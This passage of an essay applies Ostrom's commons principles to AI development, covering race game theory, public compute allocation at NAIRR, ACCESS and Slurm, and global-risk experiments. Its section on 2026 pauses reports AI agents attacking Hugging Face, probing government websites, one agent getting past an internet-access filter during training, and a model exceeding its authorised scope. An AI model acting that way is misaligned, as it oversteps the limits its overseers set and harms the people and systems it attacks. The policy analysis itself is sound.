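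Something similar may be happening to data on the web. Copying a page removes nothing from it, but Garrido-Merchán reports that rights-holders are restricting reuse because of AI training, which leaves less data for the next user. But the web should not be described as one commons with one set of users. *Please skip Hardin, just focus on Ostrom* (2023) objects to that description on the grounds that there are many successful data commons and the web is not one of them.

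The extension is therefore reasonable when the label is applied to a specific thing that runs out, such as maintainers' hours or unseen test questions, and goes too far when it is applied to everything in the layer. Garrido-Merchán defines a commons by who makes the decisions, which must be a community that pools a resource and sets its own rules for it. A company that owns its chips and keeps its weights secret falls outside that definition. The taxonomy mostly describes alternatives to such companies and doesn't identify what the companies share with one another.

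### Safety knowledge

Developers could share knowledge about how to make AI safe. If a company publishes a reliable way to tell when a model is deceiving its testers, all its rivals can use the method and the company still has it. Keeping rivals from learning it would be hard anyway. According to an essay in Lawfare, knowledge is leaky, and progress by the leading AI developer often helps the others catch up. Safety knowledge is therefore close to a public good, and the danger is that too few people will produce it.

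If a safety study costs 12 and is worth 3 to each of ten developers, it is worth 30 in total, but a developer that pays for it alone loses 9. Each therefore waits for another to pay. Clemson News' *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem* applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI experiments, because companies that kept experimenting would also benefit from the safer AI that might follow.

As with the ten fishers, what suits each developer alone leaves the group worse off, but the remedy is different. A fishery survives if its users take less. Nobody can use up a safety method, so a quota would be pointless and a boundary that shut out newcomers would do harm. Safety knowledge needs funding instead. If all ten developers contribute 1.2, each comes out 1.8 ahead. A government could also pay the whole 12 without any developer's cooperation, or one developer might be large enough to gain 13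 from the study and fund it out of self-interest. Fishers have no such shortcut, because the other nine boats can catch whatever fish one boat leaves.

However, publishing a method does not make anyone apply it. Testing a model thoroughly takes staff, compute and time that a company could have used to get ahead of its competitors, so safety also depends on companies showing restraint.

LaCroix and Mohseni (2020) studied a problem of this kind in *The Tragedy of the AI Commons*. In their model, AI researchers decide whether to follow an ethical norm at some loss to themselves, rather than how much to use a shared pasture, as the title might suggest. The group succeeds if enough of them follow the norm. Otherwise, everyone risks losing part of what they have. For example, in a group of five that needs three cooperators, each member might start with 1, lose 0.1 by cooperating, and face an expected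 loss of 0.4 if the group fails. If exactly two others cooperate, a researcher who joins them is left with 0.9, while one who refuses can expect 0.6. If nobody else cooperates, or everybody else does, cooperating loses the researcher 0.1 without changing the outcome for the group. Depending on the numbers, the group may always end up with nobody cooperating, or may settle into a mix of members who cooperate and members who don't.

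In LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations, cooperation did best in small groups, when it required little sacrifice and people thought failure was likely to bring large losses. There are few frontier developers, which helps, but they would give up a lot by slowing down. The effect of perceived risk also suggests that information could change behaviour without any penalty. But everyone in the simulations who promised to cooperate did so, which leaves out the cheating that took up so much of the villagers' attention.

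### Is racing even in the racer's interest?

Any analogy with Hardin's pasture assumes that each user gains by taking more. *Social Impact*, a section of an AI textbook, presents the tragedy of the commons as a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Many people think AI development works the same way, with each developer doing better by racing, whatever the others do. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) goes further, concluding that cooperation on AI cannot last even among developers who deal with one another repeatedly.

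In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) disputes the premise that racing to build AI is good for the companies doing it. Someone can win an ordinary arms race, but a company that builds an AI it cannot control may lose along with everyone else. Grace asks readers to imagine several cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. The fact that the cities are racing doesn't show that racing is good for them, because nobody knows whether a horse contains treasure or soldiers.

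*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, makes the point with a simple model. Two sides can each build a superhuman AI or hold back. If neither builds, nothing changes. If only one builds, it gains *W* at the other's expense, unless it loses control of its AI, which has probability *q* and costs both sides *D*. Its expected payoff is (1 − *q*)*W* − *qD*, which is positive only if *q* is below *W*/(*W* + *D*). If both build, they are equally likely to win, so their expected gains and losses cancel out and only the risk of losing control remains.

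If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 percent. The table shows what one side can expect when *W* is 10 and *D* is 90.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Risk of catastrophe 5 percent** | | |
| Hold back | 0 | −14 |
| Race | 5 | −4.5 |
| **Risk of catastrophe 20 percent** | | |
| Hold back | 0 | −26 |
| Race | −10 | −18 |

At 5 percent, racing is better whatever the rival does, which is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20 percent, racing is better only if the rival races, so each side wants to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a rabbit if they don't trust the other to stay.

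A developer that puts the risk at 5 percent will race unless it expects a penalty of more than 5. If it becomes convinced that the risk is 20 percent, it will hold back without any penalty once it trusts its rival to do the same. Better evidence about the danger, and ways for rivals to see what the others are doing, may therefore achieve more than fines. The post likewise argues that the hard part is verification and assurance, since neither side would want to break an agreement that both were keeping.

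The best reply is in the bottom right corner of the table. Even at 20 percent, a developer whose rival is racing loses 18 by racing and 26 by holding back. Bueno de Mesquita's team found the same trap with many firms. Above a certain number of competitors, firms race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. Wioletta Dziuda explained why in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had raced, so the firm may as well race and hope to win.

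Trust is also harder to establish among more developers. With the payoffs at 20 percent, a developer should hold back if it sees at least a 44 percent chance that its rival will. But suppose it has nine rivals, is 90 percent sure of each, and a single one racing is enough to spoil the agreement. The chance that all nine hold back is then only 39 percent, so it races. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asked what prevents Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei from agreeing to pause. Part of the answer is that they would have to trust one another as well as developers outside that group, including those in China.

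Developers may also disagree about the payoffs. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more, but a developer who values winning three times as much as in the table would race alone at any risk below 25 percent. People outside the companies gain little when one company beats another, so they would want everyone to stop at a much lower risk. If one developer has an unusually low estimate of the danger or an unusually strong wish to win, that can turn a stag hunt back into a race for the others. Sanctions are still useful against that developer, even if the others need only information.

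Grace is probably right that many people in AI treat the race as more inevitable than it is. But the stag hunt also resembles the conditional compliance that Ostrom found among irrigators. If racing is bad for the racer, Ostrom's account of trust and monitoring becomes more relevant to AI, and heavy penalties become less relevant.

*The social dilemma in artificial intelligence development* (2021) rejects the commons metaphor for a different reason. It places the dilemma inside companies, where employees' obligations to their employer conflict with their obligations to society. That conflict is real, but the paper attributes the pressure on employees partly to competition between companies, so the problem of what companies do to one another remains.

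### What frontier developers share

From here on, the shared resource in frontier AI means the margin of safety, which is how much risky development and release can happen before a catastrophe becomes likely. Its users are the frontier developers, who draw on it when they train or release models whose dangers they don't understand, and maintain it by testing models, securing the weights and paying for safety research. Samuel's wider resource has too many other users, including every business that installs a chatbot, for a handful of developers to govern.

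The shared resource in frontier AI fits the definition of a common-pool resource imperfectly, because it is subtractable only to the extent that one developer's haste makes the others less safe. Where developers' risks simply add up, "risk commons" is a more accurate term, since many actors each add to a hazard that they and outsiders share. Limiting what each user takes may not always protect the resource. In Bueno de Mesquita's model, when there are only a few firms, giving each one more resources can make the outcome safer, because it can put more into safety as well as speed.

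Nobody can measure how much of the margin a developer has used, so rules have to be based on something else that can be counted, such as the compute used to train a model or the dangerous tasks it can perform. Similarly, the villagers of Törbel counted cows to protect their grass.

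## Do the principles work for shared computing facilities?

Many universities and governments run computers that hundreds of research groups share. These facilities are the part of AI most like an irrigation system, because their operators know who the users are and each group's use leaves less computing time for the others. Operators usually measure use in GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one hour on one graphics processing unit, the kind of chip that does most AI work.

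Excluding outsiders is much easier at a computing facility than on a canal, because the facility only has to refuse them an account. It is harder to divide the machine fairly among people who all have a right to use it. Heavy use makes others wait but, unlike overfishing, doesn't reduce what is available later. Unused chip-hours can't be recovered, so facility operators worry about idle time as well as overuse.

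### Who gets time, and who decides

The main programme in the United States is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) leads. Its pilot began in January 2024 and was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF is making the programme permanent. *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) describes the next step, a five-year, $35 million award for the San Diego Supercomputer Center to run the programme with a partner in Texas. The pilot had reached about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years.

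NAIRR pools machines and services supplied by universities, federal laboratories and companies. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five university systems with a total of 1,360 Nvidia H100 and Grace Hopper chips. Running nonstop, those chips would provide about 12 million GPU-hours a year, but NAIRR's users don't get all of it because other programmes allocate time on some of the same systems.

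Applicants must work for an eligible organisation in the United States, and their project must involve AI. They have to publish the results openly and use their computing time within 12 months. Each proposal is less than three pages long, and at least two reviewers read it. A committee with a representative from every supplier then matches the successful projects to machines and may change how much time they get.

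ACCESS, a separate NSF programme that allocates time on some of NAIRR's machines, has more detailed rules. Small requests need only an abstract, while the largest go to a panel of volunteer experts that meets twice a year. The panel judges each request on its merits, without considering how much time is available. If its recommendations add up to far more than the machines can supply, ACCESS reduces them all using a formula that cuts large awards more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF grants.

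Britain's AI Research Resource has two supercomputers, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Dawn has 1,024 GPUs, according to the University of Cambridge's *Access to Dawn*. Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* describes three routes to computing time, run by the funding agency UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Researchers can get up to 10,000 GPU-hours for three months, and small and medium-sized organisations up to 20,000. Larger projects in priority fields such as fusion and medical research could apply for 50,000 to 1.4 million GPU-hours in a UK government call that closed in July 2026.

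Even these machines can support only a few large projects at once. UKRI had 2 million GPU-hours for one round in which applicants could request 50,000 to 150,000 each. That is enough for 40 projects if everyone requests the minimum, or 13 at the maximum. The UK government has committed £1 billion to expanding national capacity twenty-fold in five years.

In Europe, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking pools publicly owned supercomputers across member states. A 2024 amendment allowed it to set up AI Factories. Garrido-Merchán writes that these adapt that capacity for AI training and offer it to European users.

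### Unused time

Researchers often request computing time and then use it more slowly than planned. NERSC's *Allocation Reductions* gives figures for the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center, a US Department of Energy facility. On 1 April 2024, 7.3 percent of the center's projects had already used at least 90 percent of their GPU time for the year. Only 27 percent were on pace to use that much by year's end, so at least 65 percent were behind. If those projects all caught up in the last months of the year, the queue would become very long.

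NERSC therefore takes some of the unused time back during the year, and Department of Energy managers give it to other projects. The rule changes annually. In 2024, NERSC took half of any shortfall from a project's planned use. Suppose a project had 1,000 node-hours (a node-hour is one of the cluster's computers used for one hour) and planned to use 250 in the first quarter, but used only 50. It was 200 short, so it lost 100 and had 850 left.

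Taking half rather than all of the shortfall discourages projects from wasting time to protect their allocations. The same project could avoid the cut by running 200 node-hours of pointless jobs, but it would then have only 750 left, because each wasted hour saves just half an hour. If NERSC took the whole shortfall, the project would end up with 750 whether or not it ran those jobs.

ACCESS handles this less well at the end of a project, when any unused time is forfeited. A group with time left over loses nothing by wasting it, and may even gain, because a large unused balance can count against the biggest projects when they apply again. However, ACCESS releases only half of the credits for a small or medium-sized project at the start, and the researchers get the other half after they report what they did with the first.

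Britain also has a check near the start. Under one route, according to StartupMag, a team new to the national machines spends its first month on trial, and UKRI releases the full award once the team has shown it can use the machines at scale, for example by using 10,000 GPU-hours, equivalent to about 14 chips running all month.

### Fair-share scheduling

An allocation limits how much a group can use over several months, but it doesn't determine whose job runs first when the machine is busy. Many clusters leave that to a program called Slurm, which can move a group up or down the queue according to how much it has used recently. SchedMD's *Classic Fairshare Algorithm*, part of Slurm's documentation, gives this formula:

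F = 2^(−U/S)

*S* is the group's share of the machine, and *U* is its fraction of all recent computing on it. *F* ranges from 0 to 1, and jobs with a higher *F* start earlier if they are otherwise alike. Here is how this works for a group with a 25 percent share.

| Group's fraction of recent use | U/S | F |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 |
| 12.5 percent | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| 25 percent | 1 | 0.50 |
| 50 percent | 2 | 0.25 |

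Older use counts for less, at a rate the operator sets as a half-life. Suppose the group in the last row stops running jobs for one half-life, while the other groups keep the machine as busy as before. The idle group's fraction of recent use falls to 25 percent and its *F* rises to 0.50. After a second half-life, its *F* is 0.71.

Fair share is only one part of a job's priority. SchedMD's *Priority and Fair Trees* (2019) shows Slurm adding it to scores for waiting time, job size and other factors, each multiplied by a weight that the operator sets. If the weight is 1,000 for fair share and 500 for waiting time, a new job from a group with an *F* of 0.71 scores about 710, and one from a group at 0.25 scores 250. Heavy users therefore wait longer, but they still get a turn, because once the second job has waited long enough to earn the full 500, its score of 750 puts it ahead of the first group's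 new jobs. Some operators give fair share much more weight. In a mailing-list discussion, *FairShare* (2020), one of them said it was the dominant factor on their cluster.

Use by colleagues counts too. In SchedMD's worked example, one user has never run a job but has an *F* of only 0.125, because other people in the same part of the organisation have used more than their share. This gives members of a group a reason to monitor each other's use, as neighbouring farmers do on a canal. Since release 19.05, Slurm has used a different method, Fair Tree, by default, so this formula applies only where an operator has chosen it.

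### Is a lower priority a graduated sanction?

Fair-share scheduling looks like a graduated sanction, since the more users exceed their share, the longer their jobs are delayed. It also reacts faster than a village guard could, because the Slurm scheduler updates its record of past use every five minutes by default.

But the group that used 50 percent of the machine may not have broken any rule. Perhaps the other groups were on holiday and the chips would otherwise have stood idle. A low *F* isn't a record of an offence, and it affects the group only when someone else is waiting. For the same recent use, *F* is also the same whether the group has used this much once or ten times. Villages had to punish repeat offenders more harshly to keep everyone else obeying, but this isn't necessary with a scheduler, because nobody can jump the queue just by deciding to ignore it.

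Fair share is therefore closer to the rotation of fishing sites at Alanya than to the fines at Castellón, because it gives out turns. A facility still needs penalties for misconduct, such as lending an account to an outsider or running something other than what the reviewers approved. The rules at ACCESS are fairly blunt. If one project member's email address doesn't match their institution, the whole project can't submit any request, and ACCESS closes the accounts of people with prohibited foreign affiliations. Graduated penalties at these facilities are mostly for using too little.

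### How the facilities score on the eight principles

The table applies Ostrom's principles to the American and British facilities. Most of the detail comes from ACCESS because its rules are the most complete.

| Principle | What the facilities do | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | Only approved users have accounts, and each project has a set amount of time | Yes |
| 2. Rules that fit, with burdens to match benefits | Larger requests need more justification, but users don't pay for or maintain the machines | Partly |
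| 3. A say in the rules | Users give advice, and public agencies decide | Mostly no |
| 4. Monitoring by users or people who answer to them | Software meters every job, but the staff answer to the agencies that fund them | Partly |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Groups lose unused time in steps, while penalties for misconduct are less gradual | Partly |
| 6. Quick and cheap ways to settle disputes | ACCESS hears some appeals within weeks | Partly |
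| 7. Freedom to organise | Agencies can change the users' rules from above | Mostly no |
| 8. Nested institutions | National programmes, facilities and project leaders each make some of the decisions | Yes |

Garrido-Merchán rates public compute as strong on monitoring, recognition of the right to organise, and nesting, but weak on giving users a say in the rules. For NAIRR, he relied on a 2023 task force report written before the pilot began, so the rules now in force are a fair test of his judgement.

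He is right about users' say in the rules. The ACCESS staff consult a user group, the review panel and the facilities, but NSF approves the policies. After NSF issued a notice on research security in July 2025, ACCESS stopped accepting retired and self-employed researchers without institutional backing. At Törbel, by contrast, the existing rights holders decided whom to admit. NAIRR's new operations centre plans a user forum, and Internet2's *NAIRR 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) describes sessions at the March 2026 meeting for comments on how to run the programme. The forum and the sessions let users make suggestions but don't give them a vote.

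Users have some influence over how ACCESS applies its rules. People who hold allocations can serve on the review panel, although they can't attend the meeting that considers their own large request. Panel members can judge whether a colleague's project deserves computing time, but they can't change the criteria.

Garrido-Merchán is only partly right about monitoring. Slurm measures use far more accurately than any canal guard could. But facility staff answer to public agencies rather than users, and accountability to users had the highest ratio of any feature in Cox's table. Slurm's usage records also don't distinguish a job that produced a breakthrough from one with a programming mistake, so facilities have to rely on progress reports for that.

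His rating for the right to organise seems too generous. Officials at Alanya left users free to make their own rules. A government can recognise a computing programme it set up without giving the programme's users that freedom. Researchers at a public facility can form a user group, but they can't decide who gets access or how to divide the computing capacity.

The appeals process at ACCESS is quick but narrow. A researcher has four weeks to object to the panel's decision, and reviewers should reply within two. Where possible, the reviewers who made the original recommendation also handle the appeal, whereas in Valencia the head of the canal in dispute doesn't take part in the decision. A researcher whose project got nothing can't appeal and has to submit a revised request in the next round. When the formula has cut everyone's award, an appeal may have to wait for the panel's next meeting.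 The guide by Dahan and colleagues lists office hours and a help desk for NAIRR applicants but doesn't mention any appeal.

### Does the missing say matter?

The facilities may still succeed despite these gaps. A computing facility depends much less than a canal on users following the rules only if others do, because software enforces the limits. This also prevents many of the enforcement errors that made Ostrom doubt government control. Some of the irrigation systems Baggio studied succeeded without giving users a say, but they had the other features, several of which public computing lacks.

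Users lose influence over what the machine is used for. NAIRR favours work in listed focus areas, and Britain reserves its largest awards for priority fields. Researchers may know better than officials which projects are worth running, but they can't change those priorities themselves.

Shared computing facilities also depend on suppliers who can leave. By January 2026, Amazon's and Google's cloud services and one of Nvidia's were "on pause" in the NAIRR pilot. Törbel's cattle owners looked after a pasture they needed themselves, but these companies don't need NAIRR in the way its users need their machines.

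It is hard to say how well any of this works. The figure of 900 teams shows that NAIRR reaches many people, but it leaves out applicants who got nothing. A fair test would compare how long different groups wait, what happens to rejected applicants and whether users think the rules are fair, ideally across facilities that give users different amounts of control.

### Private clusters

None of these rules apply to the clusters where companies train frontier models. Britain's largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is enough to run about 160 chips for a year. Garrido-Merchán says academic and other public-interest users work with orders of magnitude less compute than the few organisations that can train at the frontier. A university group may have to give up a project if a public facility turns it down, but a company with its own data centre has no reason to apply.

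The frontier developers OpenAI and Anthropic take part in NAIRR as suppliers, providing access to their models. Every supplier has a representative on the matching committee, so they presumably help decide which projects get which resources. Applicants who want only government-funded machines can ask that private partners not see their proposals. The arrangement doesn't let researchers or NSF decide how much compute either company uses to train its next model.

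Sharing chip-hours fairly also doesn't protect the margin of safety, because it doesn't limit how dangerous the results may be. Public facilities can help maintain that margin by giving computing time to safety research, and NAIRR's focus areas include making AI easier to interpret and more secure. A private cluster could meter its jobs just as precisely as a public one, but the readings would go to the company that runs it.

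## How do frontier AI developers differ from a fishing or farming community?

The people in Ostrom's lasting cases lived near one another, made their living from the resource and suffered themselves if it failed. Paul Stern of the US National Research Council asked in *Design principles for global commons* (2011) whether her principles would still work without these advantages. In the 1970s he had run a laboratory simulation in which small groups chose between driving to work alone and sharing a car while oil ran low. He doubted that the results would hold elsewhere, because a nation of drivers can't talk face to face as a small group can. Some studies of American energy-saving programmes supported him, because programmes run by community groups and town-owned utilities did better than those run by larger, more distant organisations.

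### Six features of local commons

Stern listed six features that local commons tend to share, and contrasted local commons with global ones such as the climate and the oceans. The last column of this table applies the same six features to frontier AI.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area | One forest, bay or watershed | The planet | Developers work in a few places, but the danger has no borders |
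| Number of users | Tens to a few thousand | Millions to billions | A handful |
| Intention | Users set out to take from the resource | Damage is a by-product that few people notice | Damage is a by-product, but developers know about it |
| Interests | Users bear most of the cost of overuse | Other places and later generations bear much of it | Outsiders bear most of it, though a catastrophe would reach developers too |
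| Culture and institutions | Shared | Varied | Partly shared within a country, much less between the United States and China |
| Learning from experience | Good | Limited | Possible after small failures, perhaps not after a catastrophe |

Frontier AI therefore has fewer users than a village canal, yet an accident could affect as many people as climate change does.

Fishers go to sea to catch fish, so they know they are using the fishery. AI developers set out to build a capable model and use up the margin of safety as a by-product. Drivers warm the planet in the same unintended way, which makes the damage easy to overlook. Some of the people who run AI companies do know about the danger, since they have put high odds on a catastrophe themselves, but they can't see how much of the margin a particular training run uses.

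### Which principles still apply

Stern then judged whether each of Ostrom's eight principles would help to protect global resources and to limit the risks of new technologies.

| Principle | Applies? | Main difficulty or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear boundaries | No | Drawing a boundary around the climate makes no sense, though treaties can use national borders for enforcement |
| 2. Rules that fit | Possibly | Nobody can list all the planet's conditions, but a rule can fit one of them |
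| 3. A say in the rules | Yes | Everyone with a stake should take part, including people who don't use the resource |
| 4. Accountable monitors | Yes | Monitors should be independent of the main users and answer to everyone affected |
| 5. Graduated sanctions | Yes | Offenders and victims may live in different countries |
| 6. Cheap dispute settlement | Yes | The parties have no political system in common and may live in different centuries |
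| 7. Freedom to organise | Yes | Higher authorities should supply knowledge and money as well as permission |
| 8. Nested institutions | Yes | Lower levels may pass their costs on to others |

His example for the second principle is a carbon budget that covers about 40 years. Governments usually promise to reach some level of emissions by a target year, but carbon dioxide stays in the air so long that total emissions matter more than the level in any one year.

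Stern also added four principles. People should invest in science, because damage to a system that nobody understands is hard to monitor or penalise. They should also make rules through discussions between scientists and everyone affected, plan to revise their institutions as knowledge changes, and combine several types of institution.

His reasons for the first two apply well to AI. He expected users who are unsure about a resource to act as if the most optimistic forecast were true. He also warned that organisations with private interests may control much of the science. In AI, frontier developers own the models that outside scientists would need to study.

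Stern concluded that the principles have considerable external validity, meaning they hold beyond the original cases, but need some changes. His "yes" is weaker evidence than a ratio from Cox's table, because Cox's team could compare successes with failures, while global commons offer few successes to study. Stern instead had to reason about what would help if people could arrange it. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues (1999) counted managing large-scale resources among the most difficult challenges. According to P2P Foundation's *Design Principles for Global Commons*, the obstacles they identified included cultural diversity, faster change and the lack of a second planet to move to.

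The largest change is to the freedom to organise. Stern thought this freedom could do harm where users can shift burdens onto others, and suggested restricting it in some ways and supporting it in others.

### Few users, but perhaps no next season

The developers' greatest advantage is that there are few of them, since cooperation was more likely in small groups in LaCroix and Mohseni's simulations. They also have many opportunities to talk, and talking improved results in Janssen's experiments. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, both companies have their headquarters in San Francisco, and researchers move between rivals.

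Contact encourages cooperation mainly when people expect to keep meeting. Suppose the ten fishers from the earlier example have agreed to stay ashore. One who cheats gains 8 this season, but if the agreement then collapses, everyone loses 10 in each later season. If *p* is the chance that any season will be followed by another, an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more seasons will follow. A fisher therefore does better by keeping the agreement if 10*p*/(1 − *p*) is more than 8, which is true when *p* is above about 44 percent.

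The villagers of Törbel could expect to share their commons again the next summer, but a developer who believes that the first company to build AGI will win permanently may see no future cooperation to protect. The threat of retaliation by rivals then deters it very little. Companies can also leave in ways that villagers could not. Stern noted that global corporations can escape much of the harm from a damaged resource by moving to another country or another line of business.

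Rivalry between states also makes cooperation harder. American developers share a legal system, but Chinese developers answer to a different government, and neither group has much reason to trust the other's courts. A government that fears falling behind may press its companies to continue when they would rather slow down. Mawelle's fishers faced similar outside pressure over the number of nets.

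Unequal power also causes trouble within countries. A leading developer might welcome a limit that preserves its lead, while a company catching up would see the same limit as a way to keep it behind. The co-operative at Bodrum failed to settle such differences.

### When outsiders bear the harm

Ostrom left out of her study any resource whose users did significant harm to outsiders. The example of the ten fishers shows why this exclusion matters. In the original version, an extra trip earns a fisher 10 and does 20 of harm to the group. Now suppose only a tenth of that harm falls on the fishers. They lose 2 between them, or 0.2 each, and people elsewhere on the coast lose the other 18.

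| | Fishers bear all the harm | Fishers bear a tenth of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| One fisher's gain from an extra trip | 8 | 9.8 |
| Result for each fisher if all ten go | −10 | 8 |
| Outsiders' loss if all ten go | 0 | 180 |
| Total for fishers and outsiders | −100 | −100 |

The total damage is the same, but each fisher now gains 8 when all ten overuse the bay. The fishers have no dilemma to solve and no reason of their own to limit their trips, so meetings, monitors and graduated fines wouldn't help the outsiders. A well-organised group might even use such rules to protect a profitable business from newcomers.

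Stern therefore wanted everyone affected to have a say in the rules, and monitors to answer to them. If outsiders could make each fisher pay for the 18 of harm, a trip that earned 10 would no longer be worthwhile.

In this example, the fishers would want a limit only if they bore more than half of the harm. In general, the users' share of the harm has to exceed the gain from a trip divided by the total harm the trip does. If each trip did 200 of harm instead of 20, any share above 5 percent would be enough.

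Developers therefore have more self-interest in preventing a catastrophe than in preventing ordinary harms. A developer may lose very little if its AI system helps a criminal defraud a pensioner, but its staff and investors could be among the victims if a system escapes human control and kills a large part of humanity. But a company weighs its own losses against gains that few outsiders would share, so it may accept a risk that the public would refuse.

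Angle's *Global risk* (2015) describes reducing global risks as a global public good, which people tend to undersupply. It calls the problem especially urgent when one group acting alone can develop and use a technology with worldwide effects. A single AI developer might cause a catastrophe even if every other developer is careful, whereas one extra fishing boat can't empty a bay.

### The pauses of 2026

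If frontier developers never put safety ahead of speed, they would not have stopped any work in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both did.

OpenAI's first pause came after its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores, also stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external tests of its models' hacking abilities and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

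On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on its internet access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run and said it would pause all other training, testing and operation of its most capable models that involved tool use. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Reuters then reported, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI had shelved the October release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

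These decisions are evidence of some restraint, since the companies delayed work they wanted to do. OpenAI also made its first pause after an attack on another company, without waiting for one on its own systems.

They are much weaker evidence that developers would look after a shared margin of safety, because self-interest could explain much of what OpenAI did. OpenAI stopped after problems with its own models, like a fisher who stays in port to mend a leaking boat rather than to observe a catch limit. An agent that exceeds its authority is a poor product as well as a danger to others, and an attack on another company brings legal and political trouble.

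Unlike restraint in Ostrom's villages, the September pause also did not depend on what rivals were doing. 9to5Google reported that Google announced a new frontier model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, though it limited access at first. Anthropic had already made its own restraint depend more on its competitors. Semafor reported in February that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead.

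A pause would be better evidence if it began before any accident and rivals then matched it. Meta may have met the first condition. In September, ETV Bharat reported that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But he also implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

### Learning when a failure may be final

Groundwater users in Los Angeles agreed on limits after they had begun to deplete their basins, but while there was still water to share. Stern thought people can learn this way in local commons because the resource can recover within a generation and keeps behaving in much the same way.

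He found that global commons lack these advantages. Carbon dioxide affects the climate for at least a thousand years after people emit it. The science is difficult for non-specialists, and the system is changing, so past experience may mislead. There is only one planet, so nobody can see how another community dealt with the same problem.

In a passage quoted by P2P Foundation, David Rozas and colleagues reject this objection for global digital commons such as Wikipedia and large free-software projects, whose communities have developed ways to learn and to spread good practices. They are right that a global community can learn. But developers can't recall model weights that other people have copied, the way Wikipedia's editors can undo a bad edit, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody in a position to improve the rules.

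A long period without a disaster is also weak evidence that the risk is low. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 60 percent if the annual risk is 5 percent, and about 90 percent if it is 1 percent. A safe decade is thus only one and a half times as likely under the lower risk. Developers might credit their precautions for a safe decade that was due to luck.

### Experiments with a catastrophe threshold

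Without experience of a catastrophe, people have to act on estimates of where the danger begins. To study how well groups do this, economists have given them money and a threshold to avoid.

*Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the original experiment. Six people received €40 each and had ten rounds to collect €120 for a common fund. Each could pay in €0, €2 or €4 per round. If they reached the target, they kept whatever they had not paid in. If they missed it, they had a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of losing that money too, depending on the version.

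When missing the target carried a 90 percent risk of losing all remaining money, members who each paid €20 to reach it would keep their other €20. In a group that paid nothing, each member could expect to keep only €4. Yet only about half the groups reached the target. In the paper's own experiment, players started with unequal sums, from €20 to €60, and shared the effort unfairly. The same could happen among AI developers, since some have far more money and compute than others.

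These players knew exactly how much they needed to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested what happens when people are less sure. They had 500 students at the University of Magdeburg play in groups of ten. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every member lost €15.

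In one version, the threshold was exactly 150 chips. In the others, players knew only that it lay in a range centred on 150, with every value equally likely. Before buying, players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

Theory predicts that a slightly wider range of possible thresholds can destroy cooperation. An expensive chip costs its buyer €0.95 after the €0.05 return. If the threshold lies between 145 and 155, each chip within that range reduces the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50 to the buyer, so buying pays as long as the others buy their share. If the threshold lies between 140 and 160, the same chip reduces the chance by only 5 points, which is worth €0.75, and buying no longer pays. Buying stops paying when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

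The group would still do best by buying enough chips. With a range of 140 to 160, each player finishes €16 better off if all ten buy 16 chips each than if nobody buys any. The results were close to the prediction.

| Threshold | What happened in the ten groups | Players who kept their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | Eight avoided catastrophe | 98 percent |
| 145 to 155 | Four were certain to avoid it, and six had at least a 30 percent chance | 80 percent |
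| 140 to 160 | None avoided it | 55 percent |
| 135 to 165 | None avoided it | 46 percent |
| 100 to 200 | One reduced the risk by 7 percent | 18 percent |

With a narrow range, the game resembled a stag hunt. A wider range turned it into a prisoner's dilemma. It also made promises much less reliable, which qualifies the encouraging results from Janssen's experiments.

Barrett and Dannenberg compare the catastrophe to a punishment imposed by nature, which deters people if they know where the danger begins. Otherwise, they need to create their own penalties, such as the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

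AI developers know much less than the students did. The Paris Agreement has two limits for warming, 1.5°C and 2°C, which Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, attribute to deep uncertainty about where the danger starts. AI doesn't even have an agreed scale for setting such limits. Unlike the students, developers also don't know the odds. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) reviews research in which people who were less certain of a resource's size were more likely to overestimate it and take too much.

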